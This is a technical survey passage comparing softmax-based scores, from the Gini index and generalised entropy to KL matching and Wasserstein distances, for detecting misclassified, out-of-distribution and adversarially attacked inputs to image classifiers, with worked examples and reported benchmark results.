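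*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) trains a network on unfamiliar images by minimising the average of −log p_k over all classes, and describes this as equivalent to maximising entropy. Both goals have the same optimum, the uniform output, but they order other outputs differently, as the split output and C show. *AOE* (2026) points out that training towards uniform in this way has the side effect of shrinking the differences between logits. The derivative of KL(u‖p) with respect to z_k is p_k − 1/K, so each training step lowers the logits of classes with probability above 1/K and raises the rest.

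*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) also starts from the reverse divergence. Its score for out-of-distribution inputs, GradNorm, measures how strongly KL(u‖p) changes with the network's weights, and the paper reports that this works better than the divergence itself. For the last layer, the score is the sum of |p_k − 1/K| over the classes, multiplied by the size of the feature vector, which is not available to a detector that uses only the softmax output.

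### The Gini index and DOCTOR

The Gini index replaces the logarithms with squares:

Gini(p) = 1 − (p_1² + … + p_K²)

The Gini index is the probability that two labels drawn independently from p differ. It is 0.537 for A, 0.622 for B and 0.020 for C, and high values are suspicious. Squaring makes small probabilities negligible. The eight unlikely classes in A contribute only 0.0008 to a sum of squares of 0.463, so the index depends mainly on the top few classes. Some papers instead use collision entropy, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines as minus the logarithm of the same sum of squares. It ranks inputs in the same order as the Gini index.

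*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) used the Gini index to detect natural errors. Its detector rejects a prediction if the Gini index is more than a threshold γ times the sum of squared probabilities, which is the same as rejecting a Gini index above γ/(1 + γ). The paper also tested a version that rejects if 1 − p_(1) is more than γ times p_(1). Cattelan and Silva note that this version is equivalent to max-softmax.

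Granese and colleagues justify the Gini index by proving that the true probability of error lies between 1 − √(p_1² + … + p_K²) − Δ and Gini(p) + Δ, where Δ = 2√(2 KL(true probabilities‖p)). If the softmax probabilities are exactly right, Δ is zero, and the error probability lies between 0.32 and 0.54 for A and between 0.39 and 0.62 for B. But the bounds are then unnecessary, because the error probability is exactly 1 − p_(1), or 0.40 for both. The Gini index can therefore find errors better than max-softmax only if the softmax probabilities are wrong in a way that the smaller ones help to detect.

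After a successful attack, the softmax probabilities are badly wrong and the bounds become useless. If the true class is certain and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.001, Δ is about 7.4, so the theorem only bounds the error probability by a number greater than 7.

On image data, Granese and colleagues found almost no difference between the Gini index and max-softmax. The AUROC for natural errors was 94.0% for the Gini index and 93.8% for max-softmax on CIFAR-10, and 87.0% and 86.9% on CIFAR-100. The two tied on TinyImageNet and SVHN. The Gini index looked better on three sets of reviews, with 89.7% against 87.4% on Amazon fashion, 68.8% against 67.3% on Amazon software and 84.4% against 83.7% on IMDb.

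However, the review results do not support using more of the softmax output. DOCTOR's second version ignores the smaller probabilities and ranks inputs exactly as max-softmax does, yet the paper reports the same 89.7%, 68.8% and 84.4% for it as for the Gini index. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports an AUROC of 68.5% for this version and 93.8% for max-softmax, but two scores that rank inputs identically must have the same AUROC if it is computed exactly. The discrepancies probably come from how the curves were calculated, for instance from the range of thresholds tried.

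DOCTOR did better when Granese and colleagues first changed each image slightly, in a direction chosen from the score's gradient. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of the Gini index to 95.2%. When catching 95% of errors, it also reduced the share of correct predictions rejected from 17.9% to 13.9%. This step requires access to the network's gradients and a second softmax output.

### Generalised entropy in GEN

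Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, wanted a score that responds to small departures from a fully confident output. Their generalised entropy is

G(p) = [p_(1)(1 − p_(1))]^γ + … + [p_(M)(1 − p_(M))]^γ

The sum covers only the M most likely classes, and the exponent γ lies between 0 and 1. High values are suspicious. Liu and colleagues recommend γ = 0.1 and, for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, M = 100.

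A small exponent makes small probabilities count for much more. With γ = 0.1, a class with probability 0.01 contributes 0.63 to the score, and a class with probability one in a million still contributes 0.25. Without a limit on M, the many unlikely classes would dominate the score. If the 900 least likely of a thousand classes each have probability one in a million, together they hold less than a thousandth of the probability but add 226 to the score. Doubling each of those probabilities would add another 16, whereas the most likely class can never contribute more than 0.87.

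Liu and colleagues therefore drop the tail, because small random variations in it can change how the score orders outputs. In their experiments on ImageNet, the top 100 classes were enough, and the lowest logits seemed to add noise. The score then gives most of its weight to the classes from the runner-up down to the hundredth. Their rule of thumb, to use about 10% of the classes, does not suit small problems. With ten classes, it would leave only the top one, and the score would be equivalent to max-softmax whenever p_(1) is at least 0.5.

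Many of these scores resemble distances from the uniform output u because they come from smooth, concave entropies that treat all classes alike. At any output p, such an entropy falls below its tangent plane at u by the entropy of u minus the entropy of p. The linear term cancels because the slope at u is the same for every class. For Shannon entropy this difference is KL(p‖u), and for the Gini index it is the squared Euclidean distance between p and u.

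Liu and colleagues tested GEN with six ImageNet classifiers on four sets of out-of-distribution images. The average AUROC was 81.6% for max-softmax, 83.1% for entropy and 85.7% for GEN. For BiT, one of the six classifiers, GEN's average AUROC was 3 points higher than max-softmax's, but its false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was slightly worse (81.0% against 78.7%). The smaller probabilities seem to help less when there are only ten classes. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports out-of-distribution AUROCs for entropy and max-softmax within one percentage point of each other. Nobody had altered any of these images to fool a classifier, so the results are weak evidence of how well the scores detect attacks.

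### Which classes count most

Suppose a tiny amount of probability in A moves from the top class to another class. Max-softmax falls by the same amount whichever class receives it. Per unit of probability moved to class j, entropy rises by log(p_(1)/p_j), the gap between the two logits, and the Gini index rises by 2(p_(1) − p_j). Both therefore respond more if the probability goes to one of the unlikely classes than if it goes to the runner-up. The last column gives the ratio of the two responses.

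| Score | A | B | C | Unlikely class relative to runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.537 | 0.622 | 0.020 | 2.1 times |
| Entropy | 1.04 | 1.55 | 0.08 | 6.5 times |
| GEN, γ = 0.1, all ten classes | 6.77 | 7.43 | 5.19 | 29 times |
| KL(u‖p) | 1.55 | 0.55 | 3.82 | 67 times |

All four scores rank A, B and C in the same order. They would disagree on outputs that differ mainly in the tail, because the small probabilities there barely affect the Gini index but largely determine KL(u‖p).

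### Non-maximal entropy

When a classifier is confident, how the remaining probability is divided has little effect on entropy. Pang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed a score that leaves out the top class, called the non-maximal entropy, N(p). They divide each remaining probability by 1 − p_(1), so that the K − 1 values sum to 1, and take the entropy of the result. N(p) reaches its maximum, log(K − 1), when all the remaining classes are equally likely.

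Ordinary entropy contains this score as one of its parts:

H(p) = h(p_(1)) + (1 − p_(1)) × N(p)

Here h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) is the entropy of a two-way split. For A, the entropy is 0.673 + 0.4 × 0.916, or 1.04. When the top probability is 0.99, entropy multiplies N(p) by 0.01, so the way the remaining probability is split among the other classes barely affects the result. The non-maximal entropy is N(p) without this multiplier, so it depends only on that split and ignores the top probability. It is 0.92 for A and 2.20 for both B and C, which is the maximum for ten classes.

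Pang and colleagues treat low values as suspicious, the reverse of the rule for ordinary entropy. Their geometric argument is that an attacker who wants to change a prediction from cat to dog raises the dog logit, which makes dog stand out among cat's rivals and lowers the non-maximal entropy. If all the rivals are equal in clean images and a detector flags any drop in the score, the attacker has to raise all the rivals together, and cat loses its lead only when every class has probability 1/K. Max-softmax would flag that image because its top probability is the lowest possible.

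The argument applies to the nearest adversarial image, which lies at the decision boundary. An attacker who moves further into the dog region could reach a point where dog has a high probability and the other classes are equally probable, and neither score would flag the image there.

A network with ordinary training does not give the wrong classes equal probabilities on clean images, because a cat looks more like a dog than like a lorry. Pang and colleagues therefore used a loss called reverse cross-entropy, which first trains the network to give the true class a probability of 0 and each of the other classes 1/(K − 1). Flipping the sign of every logit then turns this reversed classifier into an ordinary one, with a high probability for the true class and nearly equal probabilities for the rest. If the reversed network's training error is α, the differences between the wrong classes' probabilities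 shrink in proportion to α². The change did not harm accuracy, and a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 7.13% with ordinary training and 7.02% with reverse cross-entropy.

Both networks were tested on CIFAR-10 against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The figures are AUROCs, with a low value of either score treated as a sign that the input is adversarial.

| Attack | Max-softmax, ordinary | Non-maximal entropy, ordinary | Max-softmax, reverse | Non-maximal entropy, reverse |
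|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sign, one step | 71.5% | 66.9% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Fast sign, repeated | 0.0% | 64.6% | 0.7% | 70.2% |
| Repeated, towards the least likely class | 16.4% | 37.1% | 64.1% | 77.8% |
| JSMA, which changes few pixels | 99.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 91.9% |
| C&W, which seeks the smallest change | 99.5% | 50.2% | 99.6% | 94.7% |
| C&W, high confidence | 0.0% | 28.8% | 0.2% | 53.6% |

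With ordinary training, the non-maximal entropy was a poor detector, because some attacks raised it and others lowered it. Training with reverse cross-entropy made the direction of the change consistent, but max-softmax still did better against the one-step attack, JSMA and plain C&W. The non-maximal entropy was more useful against attacks that made the wrong class very probable. The high-confidence C&W attack, for example, continues until the wrong class has a probability above 0.99, so max-softmax ranks almost every attacked image as safer than almost every clean one.

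How much the other probabilities help against that attack depends on the dataset. On MNIST digits, after reverse cross-entropy training, the non-maximal entropy had an AUROC of 93.4% and max-softmax 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the non-maximal entropy was only 53.6%, little better than chance. Pang and colleagues also ran an existing adaptive attack, but it targeted another detector, which measures how close an image's feature vector is to those of training images in the predicted class.

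## KL divergence from a class template or a second prediction

KL divergence from the uniform distribution ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, and it does not depend on which class has which probability. If dog and lorry exchange their probabilities, the score stays the same. The same is true of every other score discussed so far, from max-softmax to the non-maximal entropy.

With a different reference distribution, the score depends on which classes receive the probability. One option is a template, the average softmax output over clean inputs that the classifier assigns to a given class. Another is the classifier's softmax output for an altered copy of the same input.

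### KL matching

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed a template score called KL matching. With hundreds of classes, some look alike, and a classifier may divide its probability among them even for an ordinary photograph. Max-softmax then treats the photograph as suspicious merely because its exact class is hard to determine. KL matching instead asks whether an output is normal for some class:

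1. Run the classifier on a validation set of clean images and group the images by predicted class.
2. Average the softmax outputs in each group. The average for class k is its template, d_k.
3. For a new input with softmax output p, compute KL(p‖d_k) for every class k and keep the smallest value.
4. Flag the input if this value is above a threshold.

The groups depend on predictions, so the validation images need no labels.

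Suppose a classifier has three classes, with the templates (0.80, 0.18, 0.02) for cat, (0.15, 0.83, 0.02) for dog and (0.03, 0.02, 0.95) for lorry. Outputs D and E both give cat a probability of 0.70, but only D ranks dog second, as the cat template does.

| Output | Cat, dog, lorry | KL from cat template | KL from dog template | KL from lorry template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 2.87 |
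| E | 0.70, 0.02, 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.74 | 1.86 |

The smallest divergence is 0.03 for D and 0.60 for E, so a threshold of 0.3 flags E and passes D. Max-softmax, the margins, entropy and the Gini index cannot separate the two at any threshold.

This advantage shrinks when the classifier is very confident. If dog has a probability of 0.99 and cat has the other 0.01, the divergence from the dog template is 0.15. If lorry has the 0.01 instead, the divergence is 0.17. KL divergence weights each class by its probability in p, so an unusual runner-up with a probability of 0.01 changes the score very little.

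Extreme confidence does not stand out either. As the probability of dog approaches 1, the divergence approaches −log 0.83, or about 0.19. A template entry of 0.83 may well be the average of many clean images near 1 and a few much lower. Most clean dog images would then also score about 0.19, the same as an attacked image that the classifier confidently calls a dog.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested KL matching on out-of-distribution images, where it beat max-softmax on average, but they did not test it on attacks. Lorenz and colleagues later compared sixteen detectors. Only two received even a partial mark for adversarial robustness, and KL matching was not one of them.

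Templates also need enough clean data. With a thousand classes, a validation set of 50,000 images provides only 50 per template on average, and fewer for classes that the classifier rarely predicts. Each of the K templates has K entries, so storage and computation grow with the square of the number of classes. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes this as manageable for a thousand classes but prohibitive for tens of thousands. In the ImageNet tests of *MOS* (2021), KL matching took six times as long as the paper's own method, which compares groups of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves preferred the largest logit, which performed similarly and needs no templates.

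### Probabilities near zero

Class k adds almost nothing to KL(p‖q) when p_k is close to zero, but it can add an arbitrarily large amount when q_k is close to zero and p_k is not.

KL matching therefore penalises an output far more for having an unusual runner-up than for lacking a usual one. In E, the excess lorry probability contributes 0.74 to the divergence from the cat template, and the shortage of dog contributes −0.04. The reverse divergence, KL(d‖E), is 0.45, with the shortage of dog contributing 0.40 and the excess of lorry −0.05. A designer who wants to catch attacks that suppress the usual runners-up might prefer the reverse direction, but it is more sensitive to noise in the tail of each new output.

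A computer can round a very small softmax probability to zero. If q_k is rounded to zero for any class k where p_k is positive, KL(p‖q) becomes infinite. Adding a small constant to every probability avoids this, but the score then depends on the constant.

### Three distances between two predictions

The pixel changes in an attack are often finely tuned, so flipping or blurring the image may undo their effect. A clean image should keep its prediction under the same treatment. A detector can therefore run the classifier on both versions and measure how far the second softmax output, p′, lies from the first, p. Researchers have used at least three distances:

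- KL divergence, KL(p‖p′), is unlimited and depends on the order of the two outputs.
- L1 distance is the sum of |p_k − p′_k| over the classes. It ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the amount of probability that has changed class.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(p′‖m), where m is the average of p and p′. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, because no probability in p or p′ can be more than twice the corresponding one in m.

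For a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, the distances look like this:

| p | p′ | KL(p‖p′) | KL(p′‖p) | L1 | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 1.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.000001, 0.999999 | 13.82 | 13.82 | 2.00 | 0.69 |

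All three rank these four pairs in the same order. They differ mainly in that KL divergence keeps growing as a reversal becomes more confident, while the other two level off.

The detector has to run the classifier at least twice, whichever distance it uses. Like Kalita and Singh's consistency score, it also measures how stable the prediction is, so any advantage over max-softmax may come entirely from the second output.

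### KL divergence after a flip

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, flipped each image from left to right and flagged it if KL(p‖p′) exceeded a threshold. The flip is useful even for networks trained on flipped images, because such training teaches the network to label each version correctly but does not force the two outputs for one image to agree.

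The detector was tested on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 ImageNet images against the C&W attack, with an attacker who did not know about the detector. The AUROCs below are for untargeted attacks that stopped at low confidence. A gamma change alters an image's brightness curve.

| Change to the image | CIFAR-10, basic network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 93.6% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
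| Gamma change | 90.6% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Zoom by 5% | 93.2% | 97.4% | 96.4% |

When Bahat and colleagues made the attack more confident, max-softmax fell to chance or below on CIFAR-10, while the KL score continued to detect the attacks. The second prediction helped much less in detecting natural errors. The KL score had an AUROC of 85.2% on ImageNet and 83.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.2% and 83.4% for max-softmax. Bahat and colleagues also report that Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared distance behaved similarly to KL divergence, which suggests that the choice of distance mattered less than having two predictions to compare.

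They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The attacker treated "adversarial" as an extra class and looked for images that the combined system would assign to a chosen wrong class. The threshold wrongly flagged 1% of clean images. An attacker unaware of the flip detector had evaded it 2% of the time, with a mean ℓ2 change of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Change to the image | Temperature | Attacks that evaded detection | Mean ℓ2 change | Mean largest change |
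|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 1 | 100% | 1.64 | 18.5 |
| Flip | 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 | 51.5 |
| Zoom | 1 | 97% | 1.71 | 20.2 |
| Zoom | 0.16 | 55% | 6.84 | 47.5 |
| Half-pixel shift | 1 | 93% | 1.20 | 16.3 |
| Half-pixel shift | 0.15 | 84% | 4.17 | 31.8 |

The detector divides all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At temperature 1, which gives the ordinary softmax output, the informed attacker nearly always evaded detection without visible changes to the input. Lower temperatures made evasion harder and the changes visible.

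A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely classes. At a temperature of 0.12, the top two probabilities in output A change from 0.60 and 0.32 to about 0.995 and 0.005, and the other eight fall to nearly zero. The detectors that best withstood an informed attacker therefore used less of the softmax output. Bahat and colleagues give the same explanation, that a low temperature focuses the comparison on the top few classes.

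Only attackers who needed a particular wrong class had to make visible changes. An informed attacker who would accept any wrong class could evade detection with a mean ℓ2 change of 1.4, which people would not easily notice. Bahat and colleagues consider such attacks less interesting on ImageNet, where the wrong class may be a similar breed of dog. In other problems with many similar classes, such a mistake could be serious.

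### L1 distance in feature squeezing

Feature squeezing (Xu et al., 2017) removes image detail that an attacker could exploit. One squeezer reduces the number of colour values, another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and a third averages similar patches of the image. The detector computes the L1 distance between the model's output on the original image and its output on each squeezed version, then keeps the largest distance. With the maximum, each squeezer can catch the attacks it handles best, but the squeezer that removes the most detail can also cause false alarms.

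Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using clean images only, aiming for a false positive rate below 5%. The thresholds were 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet, so the detector flagged an image if squeezing moved about 60% or more of the probability to other classes. The actual false positive rates were 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and 8.3% on ImageNet. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the best combination of three squeezers detected.

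| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast sign, one step | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Fast sign, repeated | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| C&W (ℓ2), towards the next class in the list | 100% | 91.5% |
| C&W (ℓ2), towards the least likely class | 100% | 100% |
| All attacks tested | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The detector missed many more fast sign attacks than C&W attacks, even though the fast sign attacks are older and simpler. Xu and colleagues suspect that the fast sign attacks make larger changes, which mild squeezing cannot remove. The individual percentages are rough because each attack had only 100 starting images, and half of those were used to choose thresholds.

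An adaptive attack on the MNIST detector succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted as a success, but it often made the digits unreadable to people. When Xu and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate fell to 1%. They did not run this attack on their CIFAR-10 or ImageNet detectors, so the result is little evidence of robustness on colour photographs, where much smaller changes can fool a classifier.

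### Jensen–Shannon divergence in MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) gets the second prediction by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Meng and Chen trained it on clean images, so it should reproduce a clean image closely but alter an adversarial one. One of MagNet's detectors measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the classifier's outputs for the original image and its reconstruction.

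Meng and Chen found that when the largest logit was far above the rest, both outputs often put almost all their probability on the same class, which made the divergence tiny. They therefore raised the softmax temperature to 10 for one detector and 40 for another. At a temperature of 10, the top probability in C falls from 0.99 to 0.18, and the other nine classes rise to 0.09 each. At very high temperatures, the divergence is roughly proportional to the variance of the changes in the logits, so all classes count equally. High temperatures worked better against high-confidence attacks, and low temperatures worked better against low-confidence attacks.

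This is the opposite of the adjustment that helped Bahat and colleagues. The results are compatible because Meng and Chen wanted to reveal small differences left by an attacker who didn't know about the detector, while Bahat and colleagues wanted to obstruct one who did. The tail of the softmax output may contain useful evidence as long as the attacker has no reason to control it.

On CIFAR-10, the full MagNet system rejected or correctly classified between 76.3% and 100% of adversarial images, depending on the attack. The system also includes a detector based on reconstruction error and a step that repairs the image before classification, so these figures do not measure the Jensen–Shannon score alone. Xu and colleagues compared MagNet's detectors with their own at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, where Meng and Chen's design did not use the Jensen–Shannon score, MagNet detected 95.6%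 of successful attacks, compared with 78.8% for Xu and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, MagNet detected 50.5%, compared with 61.9%.

MagNet became less accurate when the attacker knew its parameters. Wiyatno and colleagues explain that the whole system is differentiable, so an attacker can use its gradients just as he would use the classifier's. Meng and Chen suggested choosing autoencoders at random to make this harder, but they tested the idea without the detectors. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites later work that found MagNet was also less effective against EAD, an attack that limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, even when the attacker did not know about the defence.

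### Later tests of image changes

*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used KL divergence as a common score to compare image transformations. It tested noise, smoothing, rotation and other transformations on ImageNet images against C&W and the one-step and iterative fast gradient sign attacks. No single transformation reliably detected all three attacks. A small network that combined the scores from nine transformations did much better, but it needs adversarial examples for training, and an attacker who knows about it can try to fool it too.

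Their review also describes Feature-filter, a detector that compares only the predicted labels before and after removing fine detail. It performed well against C&W without using any probabilities, so success against that attack does not show that a detector needs the full softmax output.

### Entropy under a sliding mask

*Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that computes entropy on altered copies of the image. The method slides a small dark square across the image, runs the classifier at each position, and averages the entropies of the softmax outputs. It flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold, by default 0.1 bits. This default is strict, because C, with a top probability of 0.99 and the rest spread evenly, has an entropy of 0.11 bits, so an image would be flagged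 even if every masked copy produced that output.

The CIFAR-10 results below, from November 2025, are for a 7×7 mask and a network with 96% accuracy. The tests used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so a detector that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. The shares of clean images flagged are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Attack | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged | Detection accuracy |
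|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
| Fast sign, one step | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| Fast sign, repeated | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best, which a defender who does not know the attack cannot do. Even with this advantage, the detector flagged almost a quarter of clean images when it caught three quarters of PGD attacks. It also needs an accurate classifier, because a weaker one often makes low-confidence predictions on clean images. With a classifier that was 80.8% accurate, detection accuracy ranged from 52% to 78% across the attacks.

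The sliding-mask score has no term for disagreement between masked copies, although Li and colleagues describe it as capturing changes in the predicted class as well as in confidence. Suppose half the copies give cat a probability of 0.999 and the other half give dog the same. Every entropy is close to zero, so the detector accepts the image even though the predicted class differs between copies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two copies equals the entropy of their average output minus the average of their entropies. It would be near its maximum for a cat copy and a dog copy, but the sliding-mask score uses only the average of the entropies.

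The method also takes a lot of computation. A 7×7 mask that moves one pixel at a time has 676 positions on a 32×32 image, and each position requires another run of the classifier. Larger steps would reduce the number of runs, but an ImageNet-size photograph has far more positions.

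## Wasserstein distances and the cost of confusing classes

A class template records which other classes usually get some probability alongside the predicted one. A designer can also supply information about the classes directly, by setting a cost for confusing each pair. The cost might be 0.2 for mistaking a husky for a malamute and 1 for mistaking it for a lorry. The Wasserstein distance uses these costs to measure how far apart two distributions over the classes are.

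### A transport problem

Suppose we want to turn the softmax output p into another distribution q by moving probability between classes. Moving one unit from class j to class k costs c(j,k), and leaving it where it is costs nothing. A transport plan gives the amount P_jk that goes from each class j to each class k, including the amount P_jj that stays. No amount can be negative. The amounts that start in class j must add up to p_j, and the amounts that end in class k must add up to q_k. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

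W(p, q) = the smallest possible sum of P_jk × c(j,k) over all pairs of classes

This is a true distance if the costs are symmetric, are zero only between a class and itself, and obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the cost between two classes is never more than the total cost of going through a third.

Finding the cheapest plan can be slow when there are many classes. As Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021) note in *WOOD*, exact methods take time that grows at least as fast as K³ log K, although an approximation reduces this to about K². The calculation is much simpler when q is a point mass, which puts all the probability on one class k. Everything must then move to k, so there is only one possible plan:

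W(p, point mass on k) = p_1 c(1,k) + … + p_K c(K,k)

This sum would be the expected cost of answering k if the softmax probabilities were right. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same sum to predict the class with the lowest expected cost instead of the one with the highest probability. A detector can use the lowest expected cost across the classes as its score and treat high scores as suspicious.

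### Equal costs

With a cost of 1 between any two different classes, the distance to class k is 1 − p_k. The nearest class is the predicted one, and its distance is 1 − p_(1), or 0.40 for A and B and 0.01 for C. This distance ranks inputs in the opposite order to max-softmax. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the same connection through decision theory, where max-softmax corresponds to the lowest expected cost when every error has a cost of 1.

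We can also measure the distance from p to the uniform distribution. Under equal costs, the optimal plan moves only the surplus, which is p_k − 1/K for each class above 1/K. The total surplus equals the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. For A it is 0.50 from the top class plus 0.22 from the runner-up, or 0.72. It is 0.50 for B and 0.89 for C. Low values are suspicious, so B is the most suspicious of the three, as it is under entropy.

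In B and C, only the top class has a probability above 1/K. The distance to uniform is then p_(1) − 1/K, which ranks such outputs in the same order as max-softmax. The other probabilities affect the score only if a second class also exceeds 1/K. With a thousand classes, 1/K is 0.001, which a second class can easily exceed.

### Similar and dissimilar runners-up

With unequal costs, the Wasserstein distance can differ between two inputs that get the same score from any method based only on the sizes of the probabilities. Suppose the top class in A is husky, with a probability of 0.60, and the runner-up has 0.32. If the runner-up is malamute, and the cost between malamute and husky is 0.2 while all other pairs cost 1, the distance to husky is 0.32 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.144. If the runner-up is lorry, the distance is 0.32 × 1 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.40.

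| Score | A, similar runner-up | A, dissimilar runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Logit margin | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Gini index | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| Wasserstein distance to uniform | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Wasserstein distance to the top class | 0.144 | 0.40 |

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, criticise entropy and the Gini index for ignoring which class receives each probability. Only a score with class-specific information, such as costs or templates, can distinguish two outputs that assign the same set of probabilities to different classes.

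The Wasserstein distance to the uniform distribution does not always depend on the cost of confusing the top two classes. Husky and its runner-up both have probability above 1/K, so the optimal transport plan moves probability from both to other classes and never between them, and the cost of confusing the two has no effect on the distance.

Class costs also do little against a confident attack. If every cost is between 0.2 and 1, the distance to the predicted class is between 0.2(1 − p_(1)) and 1 − p_(1). For C it is at most 0.01, even if every other class is completely unlike the predicted one, so C always looks safer than A. Dividing the distance by 1 − p_(1) would remove this limit, just as the non-maximal entropy ignores the top probability. The result is the probability-weighted average cost of the other classes, which is 0.36 for A with the similar runner-up and 1 with the dissimilar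 one. But for a confident output, this average would depend entirely on how the classifier divides a very small amount of probability among those classes.

With unequal costs, the class nearest to the softmax output may not be the predicted one. Suppose rose has a probability of 0.40, bus 0.35 and lorry 0.25, with a cost of 0.2 between bus and lorry and 1 between either vehicle and rose. The classifier predicts rose, at a distance of 0.60, but bus is nearer, at 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. A designer has to decide whether to use the distance to the predicted class or to the nearest one.

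The class with the lowest expected cost can differ from the most probable class only if no class has more than half the probability. Karthik and colleagues prove this for costs from a label hierarchy, and the triangle inequality gives the same result for any true distance. Answering j instead of i adds p_i × c(i,j) to the expected cost through the probability on i, and the remaining probability can reduce the cost by at most (1 − p_i) × c(i,j). The net change is therefore at least (2p_i − 1) × c(i,j), which is positive whenever p_i exceeds 0.5.

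### Where the costs come from

Many datasets come with a label hierarchy. ImageNet's classes, for example, belong to WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) describes such a tree as a natural way to represent how classes are related. Karthik and colleagues set the cost of a pair to the height of its lowest common ancestor, the smallest group that contains both classes. In a simple tree, husky and malamute might meet at "dog" (height 1), husky and tabby cat at "animal" (height 2), and husky and lorry at "object" (height 3). But classes that are close in a tree based on meaning can look very different. A killer whale is a mammal, so it may have a lower cost with a husky than with a shark, even though it looks more like the shark.

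Word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, provide costs without a hand-built tree. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015) used the distances between the vectors for photo tags in training. The model's wrong tags then tended to be closer in meaning to the right ones, though ranking performance was sometimes worse. Again, words with related meanings can describe things that look different.

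A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier mistakes each class for each other class, so it reflects which classes the classifier has trouble distinguishing. But a thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, and a classifier with 80% accuracy makes only 10,000 errors on 50,000 images. At least 98% of the pairs would have no recorded confusion, so their costs would have to come from another source.

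It is also unclear whether classes that are often confused should have a low or high cost between them. Similarity costs are low for similar classes, but Dadalto and colleagues learned weights that follow the opposite pattern. Their score, REL-U, is the sum of d(i,j) p_i p_j over all pairs of classes, where d(i,j) is the learned weight. With d(i,j) as the cost, this is the average Wasserstein distance from p to each class, weighted by the class's probability. If every pair of different classes has a weight of 1, the score is the Gini index.

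To learn the weights, Dadalto and colleagues averaged the product p_i p_j separately over misclassified and correctly classified inputs. A pair of classes gets a high weight if this product tends to be larger for mistakes, and a weight of zero if it tends to be larger for correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, the classifier often confused cats and dogs, so that pair got a high weight. A split between cat and dog therefore raises the REL-U score, which reflects how likely the prediction is to be wrong, but adds little to a score with similarity costs, which reflects how bad the mistake would be.

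The table compares how well REL-U and DOCTOR's Gini index detect natural errors without altering the images. It gives the share of errors that each detector accepts when it accepts 95% of correct predictions, so lower is better. Calibration sets the softmax temperature to bring the classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy.

| Data and network | Gini, uncalibrated | REL-U, uncalibrated | Gini, calibrated | REL-U, calibrated |
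|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 31.1% | 32.7% | 28.2% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 24.3% | 26.2% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 44.4% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 40.0% | 40.6% | 38.7% | 38.9% |
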